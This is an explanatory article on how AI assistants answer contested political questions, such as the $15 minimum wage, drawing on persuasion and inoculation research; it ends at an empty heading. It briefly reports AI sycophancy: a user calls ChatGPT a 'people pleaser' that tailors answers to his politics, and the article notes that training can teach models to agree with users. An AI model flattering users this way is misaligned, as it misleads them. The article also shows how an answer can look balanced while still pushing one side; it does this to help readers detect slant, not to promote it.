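# How AI assistants should present contested political questions

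## What counts as a contested political question, and how can an assistant answer one?

Some of the questions people ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are political. A typical one is "Should the minimum wage be raised to $15?" The form of the reply matters because, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a search engine returns a list of sources, while a chatbot returns one fluent answer. Readers of that answer also take in its choice of arguments, their order and their wording.

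Some parts of the minimum wage question are factual, such as how many workers earn less than $15 now, how many of them would lose hours or jobs if the minimum rose to $15, and how much of the cost employers would pass on to customers through higher prices. Economists disagree about some of the answers, especially on job losses, and the answers vary by place because $15 is a much bigger jump in a low-wage region than in an expensive city. But better evidence could narrow these disagreements.

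Evidence can't settle the rest. Suppose two people accept the forecast that, for every ten workers who get a raise from a minimum wage increase, one loses a job, and restaurant meals cost a little more. The first person supports the increase because it leaves ten low-paid households better off. The second opposes it because a law should not put one poor worker out of a job to benefit ten others, or because employers and workers should be free to agree on any wage they like. They agree on the facts but weigh the interests of workers, employers and customers differently. Real arguments are messier because people who like a policy often believe the more optimistic forecast too.

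A contested political question is one about public policy on which informed people disagree, at least partly because their values differ. The word "informed" excludes disagreements that would disappear if everyone knew the evidence. For example, it is a settled fact that human emissions are warming the climate, even though voters in some countries are divided about it. But what a government should do about the warming, and who should pay for it, is contested.

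Practical questions have no second side to present. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) gives examples that Americans now ask chatbots, including how to register, when the primary is, and where to find their polling place. A wrong answer can keep someone from voting.

Many questions are partly factual and partly contested. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers at Princeton University studied ChatGPT's answers in the last days before the 2026 midterm elections. They asked where Ohio's Senate candidates stand on corporate corruption, which the public record can mostly answer. They also asked, "How have the tariffs affected the country?" That is factual in form, but any reply has to choose which effects to mention (prices, factory jobs, government revenue), and that choice reflects a judgment about what matters. In a third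 question, the user cares most about the cost of living and wants to know whom to vote for in Texas. The user supplies the value, but the assistant has to work out which candidate serves it best, which is itself contested.

### Ways to answer

An assistant that receives the minimum wage question has roughly six options.

| Way of answering | Example |
|---|---|
| Decline | "I don't discuss political issues, so I can't help with this one." |
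| Argue one side | "Yes, because $15 would raise the pay of people who work full time and still can't cover the rent." |
| Argue one side and rebut the other | "Yes; critics predict heavy job losses, but several studies of past increases found few." |
| Set out both sides evenly | "Supporters say full-time work should keep a family out of poverty, while opponents say a higher wage floor shuts out the least experienced workers." |
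| State its own opinion | "I think the increase is a good idea, because I'd put the needs of the lowest paid first." |
| Adapt to the user's politics | "Since you run a small shop and distrust federal rules, you'll probably see this as one more cost from Washington." |

Researchers who study persuasion have names for some of these. A one-sided message gives arguments for one position and does not mention the other. A refutational two-sided message argues for one position, mentions opposing arguments and rebuts them. A non-refutational two-sided message argues for one position and mentions opposing arguments without rebutting them ("Some employers would hire less, but $15 is still the right wage"). In all three, the writer is trying to persuade the reader of one position. A balanced answer gives each main position its best case on equal terms and advocates none. The older experiments mostly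 compared one kind of advocacy with another, so "two-sided" in that research usually does not mean "balanced".

An assistant can also combine these options. It can set out both sides and then add an opinion, or argue one side at the user's request (for a debate speech, say) without presenting the view as its own. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a case that combined refusing with helping. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, went through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT in September. He reminded the chatbot that it had once flatly refused to answer a political question. This time it replied that it shouldn't tell him how to vote, but that it could compare the candidates by criteria he chose. Johnson then described his politics: he usually votes Republican, though not for candidates from the Make America Great Again movement, and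 is on the left on immigration. ChatGPT could then adapt its answers to his views, and Johnson suspected that it would, calling it "kind of a people pleaser".

### Where a default answer comes from

A large language model produces a reply about the minimum wage one word or piece of a word at a time, using probabilities it learned in training. Nobody at an AI company writes the reply in advance. A default answer is the answer a model produces when it has no special instruction about political stance.

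The model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of web pages, books and articles. If that collection contains more arguments for one position, or more polished ones, the model becomes more likely to reproduce them, even though no one decided that it should.

A model with only this training is a poor assistant, and may follow a question with more questions instead of answering it. Developers therefore show people pairs of replies, ask which is better, and train the model to produce the kind these raters prefer. Some companies use another model, which applies written principles, to do part of the rating. The raters' tastes and guidelines shape how cautious, opinionated and agreeable the model becomes. For example, the model can learn to agree with users if raters prefer replies that agree with them.

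Finally, the developer gives the model written instructions before the user's first message, and the user normally doesn't see them. They may cover tone, length, web search and sensitive topics. The Algorithms+Elections Project points out that these instructions, along with search tools and a memory of earlier conversations, make consumer chatbots substantially different from the models that researchers usually query through a programming interface. If the hidden instructions include a rule about politics, the reply in the app is no longer strictly a default answer, though the user has no way of noticing.

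Outsiders can rarely tell which of these steps produced a tilt. Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or choose the sources for the models' answers.

### How many people ask

Surveys of Americans in 2026 give very different figures. At the low end, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of US adults, or roughly 20 million people, were using chatbots to find information about the 2026 elections. The figure comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults conducted between October 12 and 18. According to a news report on the survey, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 76% of these users wanted candidates' positions on issues, 71% wanted to check something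 they had heard or read, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. Another 40%, some of them the same people, had practical questions about registration, polling places or voting by mail. These shares are based on 427 people, with a margin of error of nearly six percentage points.

At the high end, the Algorithms+Elections Project cites a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center that put the figure at 40% of adults. The project attributes the gap to how pollsters ask the question, and other surveys show how much that can matter.

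The figures differ partly because some are shares of all adults and others are shares of chatbot users. The 8% of adults in Pew's October survey are 15% of chatbot users. In Britain, AISI found that 32% of chatbot users had looked for information relevant to their vote around the 2024 general election, which came to 13% of eligible voters. Journalists sometimes confuse the two. NPR wrote that about 42% of chatbot users search for information with them, but that is the share of all adults in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). In its detailed results, Pew Research Center (2026) put the share of chatbot users at 86%.

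The answer options also matter. In an earlier Pew Research Center survey, *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, 2% of adults got news from chatbots often, 7% sometimes and 16% rarely, so the total is 9% or 25% depending on whether "rarely" counts. Fewer people will say yes when asked whether they are doing something this month than when asked whether they have ever done it. The results also depend on what counts as using AI. According to Pew Research Center, 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and someone who reads one about a candidate may not think of it as asking a chatbot.

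Other estimates fall near the bottom of the range. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites recent surveys in which 10 to 15 percent of Americans use chatbots to learn about elections, and *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) predicted that 15 percent of voters would seek information from them in the fall. About a tenth of adults is the safer estimate for deliberate use during a campaign. But all of these surveys asked about elections, and a person who asks a chatbot about abortion or the minimum wage with no candidate in mind could truthfully answer no to all of them. The number of people who bring contested questions to an assistant is therefore probably higher, and nobody has measured it well.

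### How to read the experiments

People who consult chatbots about politics differ from people who don't. In Pew's October survey, 11% of adults under 50 used them for election information, compared with 4% of those 50 and over. Comparing the opinions of users and non-users therefore reveals little about the chatbot's effect. Researchers can solve this problem by assigning people to treatments at random, which makes the groups alike on average before the experiment starts. AISI ran randomised trials with 2,858 people in the UK, who researched topics such as immigration with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups knew more afterwards, by almost the same amount. Without the search engine group, AISI might have credited the chatbot with a gain that ordinary searching also produces.

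To measure opinions, researchers use attitude scales. AISI's ran from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree); others run from 0 to 100. To compare studies with different scales, researchers divide the change by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average:

SD effect = (average in one group − average in the other) ÷ SD

If opinions on a 0–100 scale have an SD of 25, a shift of 5 points is an effect of 0.2 SD, which would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 58th percentile. The same conversion works for other ratings. The Algorithms+Elections Project measured the slant of ChatGPT's answers (how much an answer favours one side), and one of its main effects was 0.12 SD, or roughly 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. It reports p < 0.001 for this effect, meaning that if there were no real effect, chance would produce a gap at least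 this large less than once in a thousand tries. A low p-value is evidence that an effect exists, but it doesn't measure the effect's size.

Older persuasion studies often report a correlation (*r*) instead, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. For two groups of equal size, an effect of *d* SD converts to *r* = *d* ÷ √(*d*² + 4), so an effect of 0.2 SD is a correlation of about 0.10. A reader who mistakes these correlations for SD effects will think the older effects were about half as large as they were.

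A meta-analysis pools many studies of the same question into one average, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. The average is steadier than any single result, but any flaws in the studies carry over to it, and it will be too high if journals printed only the studies that found something. With preregistration, researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data, so they can't try twenty comparisons and report only the one that worked. Stanford researchers preregistered a test of an AI voter guide with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Much of the older work on two-sided messages dates from before preregistration was common.

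## Does mentioning the other side make a message more persuasive?

Research on this question goes back to the Second World War. Early in 1945, after reports that soldiers expected the war to end soon, the US Army issued a directive to impress on them how much fighting remained. The producers of its orientation programmes disagreed about whether to mention the reasons for optimism. Some thought that mentioning them would only raise doubts. Others thought that soldiers who already believed these arguments would rehearse them during the programme and resent the programme for leaving them out.

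### The wartime experiment

Three psychologists, Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield, tested the two views for the War Department. Schramm (1960) reprinted their 1949 report in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*. The psychologists used two versions of a radio commentary on the Pacific war. Program A ran for about 15 minutes and gave only reasons to expect a long war, such as the distances involved and the large part of the Japanese army that American troops had not yet fought. Program B contained all of this plus about four minutes on American advantages, including naval victories and Japan's shipping losses. In both versions, the commentator concluded that the war would last at least two years after victory in Europe.

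Eight platoons heard Program A during their weekly orientation hour, eight heard Program B, and eight heard neither. All the men had filled out what looked like a general survey a week or so earlier, and the researchers could match the two questionnaires for 625 of them. The main question was how long the Pacific war would last after victory in Europe. The researchers took the share of men who lengthened their estimate by at least six months, subtracted the share who shortened it, then subtracted the same figure for the platoons that heard neither program.

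Overall, the two programmes tied. But they worked differently on different men:

| Group of men | Net change after Program A (one side) | Net change after Program B (both sides) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected a war of less than two years | 36% | 48% |
| Expected a war of two years or more | 52% | 23% |
| Had not finished high school | 46% | 31% |
| Had finished high school | 35% | 49% |

In a summary that the Social Science Research Council published in June 1949, Hovland and his colleagues wrote that the best use of opposing arguments depends on the audience. They concluded that an advocate should mention the other side to people who disagree or are well educated, and leave it out for less educated people who already agree.

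The evidence for this rule was thin. When the researchers split the men by both opinion and schooling, Program B did better in three of the four groups. The exception was men who had not finished high school and already expected a long war, whose net change was 64% after Program A and −3% after Program B. Only about one man in four expected a long war, so if schooling divided them evenly, roughly 27 men in this group heard Program B. The researchers calculated that such a large gap would arise by chance less than one time in 100, but their calculation treats the men as individually assigned, when whole platoons were assigned together. Men in the same platoon share news and argue with each other, so the real uncertainty was larger.

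Program B also had an unforeseen weakness. Neither program mentioned that the Soviet Union might join the war against Japan, because the Army could take no position on it. After Program B, 23% of the men wrote that Russian help was missing, compared with 13% after Program A. Among the optimists who were counting on a great deal of Russian help, 53% of those who heard Program A said it did a good job of giving the facts, compared with only 37% of those who heard Program B. The men apparently accepted Program A as the case for one view, and held Program B to a higher standard because it seemed to cover everything. An assistant that sets out both sides invites the same scrutiny. This result probably applies to assistants better than the others do, because it concerns what an audience expects from a message that looks complete.

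### What the pooled experiments found

By the 1990s researchers had run about a hundred more comparisons of one-sided and two-sided messages, with conflicting results. In a 1991 meta-analysis, Mike Allen proposed that the results conflicted because experimenters had called messages "two-sided" whether they rebutted the opposing arguments or only mentioned them. When he separated the two kinds, messages that rebutted the opposing arguments were more persuasive than one-sided messages, and messages that only mentioned them were less persuasive. Whether the audience already agreed did not explain the pattern. *Testing a model of message sidedness* describes an experiment that compared all three formats directly and found the same ranking across 17 messages.

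*Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) gives the main averages from another meta-analysis, which the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe published in 1999. Refutational messages, which rebut objections, were more persuasive than one-sided messages across 42 studies, with a correlation of 0.08. Non-refutational messages, which mention objections but leave them unanswered, were less persuasive than one-sided messages across 65 studies, with a correlation of −0.05. These correlations correspond to an advantage of 0.16 SD for rebutting an objection and a disadvantage of 0.10 SD for leaving it unanswered. Both effects are small, equal to a gain of 4 points and a loss of 2.5 on a 0–100 opinion scale with an SD of 25. If one reader of a refutational message and one reader of a one-sided message were picked at random, the first would be closer to the advocate's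 position about 54 or 55 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

O'Keefe's explanation of the gap is straightforward. An advocate who raises an objection and doesn't answer it has handed the audience a reason to disagree, while an advocate who answers it has taken on the work of defending the position. (Whether rebuttals also make people harder to persuade later is a separate question.)

Whether mentioning the other side makes a message more credible depends on the subject. Outside consumer advertising, O'Keefe found that refutational messages were more credible than one-sided ones, while non-refutational messages were neither more nor less credible. In advertising, messages that admitted a drawback without answering it were more credible than one-sided ones but no more persuasive. Refutational advertisements showed no clear difference on either measure, though there were few studies of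 them. If political arguments behave like the other non-commercial topics, refutational messages are both the most persuasive and the most credible.

O'Keefe also tested the wartime rule about audiences and found that neither people's initial position nor their education had a substantial influence on which format worked better. Hovland's subgroup results may have been due to chance or specific to those soldiers and that topic, so they are a poor reason to give less educated users a one-sided answer.

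### Why the better format can fail

O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) compared the effect of mentioning the other side with the effects of other choices that persuaders make, such as using humour or telling a story. They reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 such choices, with 280,591 participants. The typical choice made a difference of about *r* = 0.10, or 0.2 SD. The choice between a one-sided and a two-sided message had the smallest average effect of the 30, at *r* = −0.002. This average covers 107 comparisons, which matches the total of O'Keefe's 42 refutational and 65 non-refutational comparisons, and the effects of those two types nearly cancel out.

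An average near zero can still hide large effects in both directions. Two kinds of interval help to separate these possibilities:

- A 95% confidence interval gives the plausible range for the average effect. Here it runs from −0.035 to 0.030, so the average is almost certainly tiny.
- A 95% prediction interval gives the range in which the effect in the next similar study will probably fall. Here it runs from −0.277 to 0.273, or about −0.58 to 0.57 SD. On the 0–100 scale, that is up to 14 points in either direction.

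Adding studies narrows the confidence interval because the average becomes more stable. It narrows the prediction interval much less if the true effect varies from one message to another.

Mixing the refutational and non-refutational studies accounts for some of this spread, but probably not most of it. O'Keefe and Hoeken also calculated averages for narrower conditions, such as one type of message or audience. Of these averages, 52 differed significantly from zero, but for 49 of the 52 the prediction interval still included both positive and negative values. The median width of these intervals was 0.46. If the effects of rebuttals vary that much around their average of 0.08 and follow a bell curve, a refutational message would do worse than a one-sided message about one time in four.

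This could happen in several ways. The rebuttal may be weak. It may introduce readers to an objection they had never considered, or it may answer a minor objection when the reader has a better one in mind, as the men who were counting on Russian help did. It is hard to tell which explanation is right because experimenters usually write only one message in each format, so one clumsy rebuttal can look like a failure of the format. Hovland's team had already faced a version of this problem when Army agencies kept asking which medium worked better. The team replied that a fair test needed a sample of products from each medium, just as it needed a sample of soldiers.

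Only two of the 30 choices had a prediction interval entirely above zero. One was a sales technique that briefly confuses the listener with odd wording and then offers a reason to say yes. The other was giving more evidence, which had an average effect of *r* = 0.225, or 0.46 SD. That is nearly three times the advantage of a rebuttal, and much more dependable. The experiments again concerned advocates, but the result suggests that an assistant could give each side one paragraph and still favor one side by filling only that side's paragraph with evidence.

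### Does it matter which side comes first?

Any answer that covers both sides has to put one of them first. The experiments on order disagree, partly because they measured different outcomes.

Xu and Petty (2024), in *Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for a Variety of Deeply Entrenched Attitudes*, ran three studies with 963 people. Those with strong attitudes said they were more open to the opposing position after a two-sided message than after a one-sided one. In another paper from the same year, Xu and Petty found that acknowledging the reader's own view increased openness more at the end of the message than at the beginning.

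Openness is a weaker outcome than a change of opinion, because a person can say that the other side deserves a hearing without changing their mind. The version with the early acknowledgement also revealed its purpose by opening with "Before explaining why wearing face masks is important", so a reader who disliked masks knew it would argue for masks before reaching the acknowledgement.

*Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026) reports three experiments that measured changes of belief among 1,124 supporters of homeopathy. The supporters read two short texts, one describing individual studies that had found homeopathy effective and the other explaining the scientific consensus that it works no better than a placebo. In the first two experiments, the researchers also asked after each text how trustworthy research on homeopathy is. People who read the favourable studies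 first were more likely to end up saying that homeopathy doesn't work than people who read about the consensus first, by 16 percentage points in the first experiment and 15 in the second.

The researchers repeated this result in a third experiment, with a gap of 18 points, and then tested what caused it. When they left out the question between the two texts for some groups, the advantage disappeared. Their explanation is that people who have just called the research trustworthy feel committed to that answer, so they find it awkward to dismiss the same research a minute later when it contradicts them.

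The third experiment also included a group that read only the consensus. This one-sided message changed the most minds, and three of the four two-sided versions did significantly worse. The exception presented the favourable studies first and then the question. That fits O'Keefe's result for non-refutational messages, because the two-sided texts never explained what was wrong with the favourable studies. They answered those studies only indirectly, by pointing to the evidence as a whole.

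Whether homeopathy works is a factual question, so these results don't transfer directly to abortion or taxes. But a conversation with an assistant is more like the version with the question than a leaflet is. If a chatbot sets out one side, asks "Does that seem reasonable to you?" and then sets out the other, it follows the same design, and the order of the sides might matter when it otherwise wouldn't. This remains a guess until someone tests it with a chatbot and a political question. Until then, an assistant that varies which side comes first at least avoids pushing every user in the same direction.

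### The minimum wage answer in four formats

The formats differ by only a little text, as the answers below to "Should the minimum wage be raised to $15?" show. Italics mark the sentences that push the reader towards a yes.

A one-sided answer does nothing else:

> *Yes, the minimum wage should rise to $15. People who work full time should be able to pay the rent, and many on the present minimum can't. Better pay also makes workers less likely to quit, which saves employers the cost of training new ones.*

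A non-refutational answer concedes something and moves on:

> *Yes, the minimum wage should rise to $15. People who work full time should be able to pay the rent, and many on the present minimum can't.* Some employers would hire fewer people or cut hours. *Even so, $15 is the right wage.*

A refutational answer raises the same objection and answers it:

> *Yes, the minimum wage should rise to $15. People who work full time should be able to pay the rent, and many on the present minimum can't.* Opponents warn that employers would hire fewer people or cut hours. *But several studies of past increases found few job losses, and employers save money when fewer workers quit.*

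A balanced answer has no sentences to mark:

> Supporters of a $15 minimum wage say that people who work full time should be able to pay the rent, and that employers save on training when fewer workers quit. Opponents say that employers would hire fewer beginners and cut hours, and that a small-town shop can't absorb an increase that would hardly affect a big-city one. Economists disagree about how many jobs an increase of this size would cost. The choice also depends on how someone weighs higher pay for most low-wage workers against lost work for some.

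The refutational answer is easy to recognise as advocacy because it opens with "Yes". Without the opening, and with the first argument credited to supporters, it becomes this:

> Supporters say that people who work full time should be able to pay the rent. Opponents warn that employers would hire fewer people or cut hours, *but several studies of past increases found few job losses.*

This version states no opinion and gives each side one sentence, but it answers only the opponents' argument. "Some say X, but" is the structure of the refutational message, which on average is the most persuasive of the three formats advocates use. An answer can therefore mention both sides and still push one, and a scoring method that only checks whether both sides appear would miss this. People who study two-sided messages take this for granted. *Using two-sided messages to combat misinformation* (2025) defines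 them as messages that "acknowledge both sides of an issue while still advocating for one".

The assistant can keep the rebuttal and balance the answer by challenging both sides. It can add the opponents' reply, for example that an increase to $15 would be larger than many of the increases in those studies and would hit low-wage regions hardest. It can also test the supporters' claims as hard as the opponents', by asking how much employers save when fewer workers quit.

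### How far this carries over to an assistant

The 0.16 SD figure is the difference in persuasiveness between an advocate who answers an objection and one who ignores it. It doesn't measure how far either moves readers who would otherwise have read nothing. An assistant that slips from a balanced answer into a refutational one makes a bigger change, because it starts to advocate a position. The experiments in these meta-analyses did not measure the effect of that change, which could be well above or below 0.16 SD, so the figure can't show that the effect is too small to worry about.

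A rebuttal may also be correct, and leaving a false factual claim uncorrected misinforms the reader. A single rebuttal is therefore weak evidence of slant. The evidence is stronger if an assistant regularly rebuts one side's arguments and not the other's, even though the facts are equally uncertain for both.

Readers may also respond differently to an assistant than to a campaigner. Schramm's collection includes a 1951 experiment in which Hovland and Walter Weiss gave Yale students identical articles on subjects such as a steel shortage, attributed either to a source the students trusted or to one they didn't. In the main analysis, 61 students each read four articles. With a trusted source, a net 23% of the readings moved the student's opinion towards the article's conclusion, compared with 6.6% for a distrusted source. Four weeks later the gap had closed, because agreement with the trusted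 sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had grown. If people regard an assistant as a neutral reference, a one-sided rebuttal from it could at first persuade them more than the same words in a campaign leaflet. It could persuade them less if they suspect the assistant of bias.

The largest obstacle to applying this research is its measure of success. The experimenters chose a conclusion and measured how far people moved towards it. A balanced answer has no such conclusion, so a low score would not be a failure, and a high score might be a warning sign. A high score also doesn't mean that people have come closer to the truth. Hovland's commentator told soldiers to expect at least two more years of war after victory in Europe, and the researchers counted every longer estimate as a success, but Japan surrendered about three months after Germany. A test of balanced answers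 would have to measure something else, such as how much readers know about the dispute afterwards and whether they can state the case of the side they reject.

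## Do rebuttals and warnings make people harder to persuade?

The experiments on two-sided messages mostly measured people's opinions right after they read one message. A rebuttal might also matter later, when the reader hears the same objection from someone who believes it. In the early 1960s the American psychologist William McGuire began to study how people could learn to resist persuasion, and he modelled his answer on vaccines, which expose the body to a weakened virus so that it can build defences before it meets a strong one. Inoculation, in his sense, means making people resistant to later persuasion by warning them of it and rebutting weakened counterarguments in advance.

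### From threat to rebuttal

McGuire started from the idea that people avoid arguments against what they believe. If everyone around them shares the belief, they may never hear such an argument. They stay confident but have no replies ready. Giving them more reasons for the belief doesn't help much, because people who already feel sure see little point in studying the reasons.

An inoculation message therefore begins by making people feel that their belief is less safe, a feeling researchers call threat. *Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to produce it. The message can warn people that someone will attack their view, or it can present an objection they didn't expect. Either way, they have a motive to prepare. The message then states a few objections in weak form and answers each one. When people later meet a strong version, they have a reply and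 a reason to look for others.

*Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion* (Compton, Jackson and Dimmock, 2016) gives the example of a message for teenagers who dislike smoking. The message warns them that friends will put pressure on this attitude, then raises something a friend might say, such as that smoking isn't really bad for you, and explains why that is wrong. Compton and colleagues say the method requires an audience that already holds the view the message protects.

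### McGuire's test with health beliefs

*The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) reports one of the early experiments on this question, conducted with 168 psychology students at the University of Illinois. McGuire chose four health beliefs that students almost never questioned: everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray, penicillin has been a great benefit to mankind, people should brush their teeth after every meal, and everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. He told the students he was developing a test of analytical thinking for choosing government staff. To help hide the real purpose, he had them read passages of about 600 words and underline the most important clause in each paragraph.

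Some passages defended a belief and others attacked it. A supportive defence gave two reasons for the belief, for example that regular check-ups catch illnesses early. A refutational defence raised two objections, for example that yearly check-ups for everyone would swamp medical facilities, and answered them in detail. An attack developed two objections at length, with what looked like factual evidence. These were either the objections the defence had already answered or new ones. Each student got a different combination of passages for each of the four beliefs, then rated all four on a scale that ran up to 15 for complete agreement.

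| What students read about the belief | Average belief afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.44 |
| Attack only | 9.94 |
| Supportive defence, then attack | 10.54 |
| Refutational defence, then attack with the same objections | 12.16 |
| Refutational defence, then attack with new objections | 9.96 |
| Both defences, then attack with new objections | 11.25 |

An attack with no prior defence lowered belief by 2.5 points. Rebutting the same objections in advance prevented almost 90% of that loss, while supporting arguments prevented about a quarter, which was too little to rule out chance. Yet before any attack, the supporting arguments had raised average belief to 13.48 and the rebuttals hadn't raised it at all, so a message can strengthen a belief and still leave it vulnerable to attack.

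On their own, the rebuttals gave no protection against new objections, which does not fit the vaccine comparison well, though other experiments by McGuire had found some protection. But when students read rebuttals and supporting arguments together, a new attack weakened their belief only about half as much as it otherwise would have. McGuire proposed that the rebuttals showed students their belief was open to attack, so they paid attention to reasons they would otherwise have skipped as obvious.

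### Later tests

Fransen and colleagues repeated McGuire's first inoculation experiment, which he had published with Demetrios Papageorgis earlier in 1961. They used 679 students at Dutch universities, with two to seven days between the defence and the attack. The beliefs under attack were that antibiotics have been of great importance and that investing in education matters. Rebuttals again protected people better than supporting arguments or no defence. Before the attack, the researchers had to drop 188 students who weren't sure enough of one or both beliefs, because the design needs beliefs that nearly everyone holds. The same rule would exclude much of the public from a study on abortion or the minimum wage.

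In 2010 the communication researchers John Banas and Stephen Rains pooled 54 comparisons in a meta-analysis, many of them on topics more disputed than toothbrushing. Inoculation messages produced more resistance than supportive messages or no message. They also worked against arguments they had not rebutted, which McGuire's 1961 rebuttals alone had failed to do. But messages that made people feel more threatened did not make them significantly more resistant, as the theory had predicted they would. Perhaps the rebuttals cause most of the resistance, or perhaps researchers measure threat badly.

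This evidence has two weak points. Fransen and colleagues note that only about half of the pooled studies compared inoculation with a supportive message. They also note that many later experiments measured attitudes only once, after the attack. We can't tell from such a study whether the rebuttals made people resistant or simply persuaded them at the start, as refutational two-sided messages do.

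How long the protection lasts is also uncertain. Compton and colleagues describe a study of American seventh-graders in which inoculation helped only those with low self-esteem resist smoking. The researchers followed up for up to 84 weeks after the students watched the inoculation videos. By then, they found no effect on intentions to avoid smoking and only a weak one on attitudes.

### Better judgement or more suspicion?

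More recently, researchers have mostly moved from protecting one belief to teaching people the techniques that manipulators use, so that they can recognise misinformation on any subject. Two popular browser games, *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, take this approach. Researchers ask players to rate news items before and after a game, and early studies reported that players became better at rejecting fake ones. But this doesn't show that players became better at telling fake news from real news, because they may have become more sceptical of all news.

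Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* explains that psychologists can separate discrimination from response bias using signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar operators in the Second World War. Discrimination is how well someone tells true items from false ones. Response bias is a general tendency to call items true or to call them false.

Suppose a woman reads 100 true and 100 false headlines. Before the game she believes 70 of the true ones and 40 of the false ones. The game could then change her in either of these ways:

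| | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | Correct out of 200 | Discrimination (*d′*) | Response bias (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 70 | 40 | 130 | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| Afterwards, if she is only more suspicious | 50 | 22 | 128 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Afterwards, if she is a better judge | 77 | 32 | 145 | 1.21 | −0.14 |

The last two columns come from these formulas:

*d′* = z(share of true headlines believed) − z(share of false headlines believed)

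*c* = −½ × [z(share of true headlines believed) + z(share of false headlines believed)]

Here z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 40% becomes −0.25. A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and a higher *c* means more suspicion.

In the suspicious version, the player gets slightly fewer headlines right than before the game, because she now disbelieves half of the true ones. A researcher who counted only rejected false headlines would still prefer this version, because the player rejects 78 of them, compared with 68 in the other version.

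*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) applied this kind of analysis to five earlier studies of the two games. Where the true and fake items were comparable, players had become more suspicious of all news and no better at telling true from fake. Stafford mentions an independent 2024 experiment by Emma Hoes and colleagues that found the same pattern in new data.

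Supporters of inoculation replied with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos made participants better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious overall. Stafford found this persuasive but noticed that all the data came from the research group's own studies. If these studies shared a flaw, such as fake headlines with unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation, combining them would not correct it.

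Another large analysis reached the opposite conclusion. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* combined 30 experiments with 30,530 participants ("prebunking" means acting before people meet the misinformation). It is a network meta-analysis, which compares several treatments by linking studies that share a comparison group. Inoculation made people more likely to judge information false but did not make them better at telling true from false. The evidence on inoculation is weaker than the total number of participants suggests, because only 2,711 of them received inoculation alone, according to the supplement. In the main analysis, only 729 of 19,260 did. Most of the others were in control groups or had media literacy lessons.

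*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a pooled analysis of 42 studies, found that inoculated people rated misinformation as less credible, by 0.36 SD, and real information as more credible, by 0.20 SD. That would be the best result of all, but Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) have challenged the analysis's methods in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*.

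In all the analyses, inoculated people reject more false news, but estimates of how much true news they also reject differ. An independent group testing realistic headlines would do more to settle this than pooling the existing studies again.

### What an assistant's rebuttals might do

Part of the refutational answer about the minimum wage closely resembles an inoculation message, because it raises the opponents' warning about lost jobs and hours and immediately answers it. A user who later hears a café owner explain why she cut her staff's hours already has a reply. If an assistant regularly rebuts only one side's arguments, it could make its users more resistant to persuasion by that side.

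In McGuire's experiment, the refutational defence had no visible effect until the attack came. Researchers studying chatbots could easily miss any such protection if they asked users for their opinions only straight after an answer.

All of this is inference. McGuire and his successors tested written messages, videos and games, but none of their experiments had a chatbot rebut one side of a contested political question and then showed its users that side's best case. The effect could well be weaker with a chatbot. McGuire's students almost all agreed with the belief he was protecting, whereas many people who ask about the minimum wage already oppose an increase. If an assistant rebuts the case against an increase, they may see an attack on their view and look for a better argument to defend it. An assistant's rebuttal is also often one sentence long, while McGuire's ran to several hundred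 words.

An assistant that challenges both sides equally gives its users counterarguments to both. This seems fairer than challenging only one, but it might also make users slower to accept a good argument from either side, and nobody has measured whether it does.

In principle, an assistant can teach people to spot manipulation without choosing a side. It could suggest that users check whether a figure on job losses comes from one city or many, and whether a campaign video presents one worker's story as typical. This advice applies to both trade unions and employers. But the experiments on technique training asked people to sort reliable news from unreliable news. We can only guess whether such training helps with honest disagreements about values, or whether it would affect both sides evenly. Advice to distrust emotional stories, for example, will count against whichever campaign tells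 more of them.

*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* partly tests whether warnings make people harder to persuade. In exploratory analyses, participants who received an inoculation focused on accuracy became slightly better (by 0.11 SD) at spotting false statements in favour of delaying climate action, but no better at spotting false statements in favour of climate action. Their judgements of true statements on either side did not change meaningfully, so the inoculation did not make them more suspicious of true claims.

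### A short warning before the conversation

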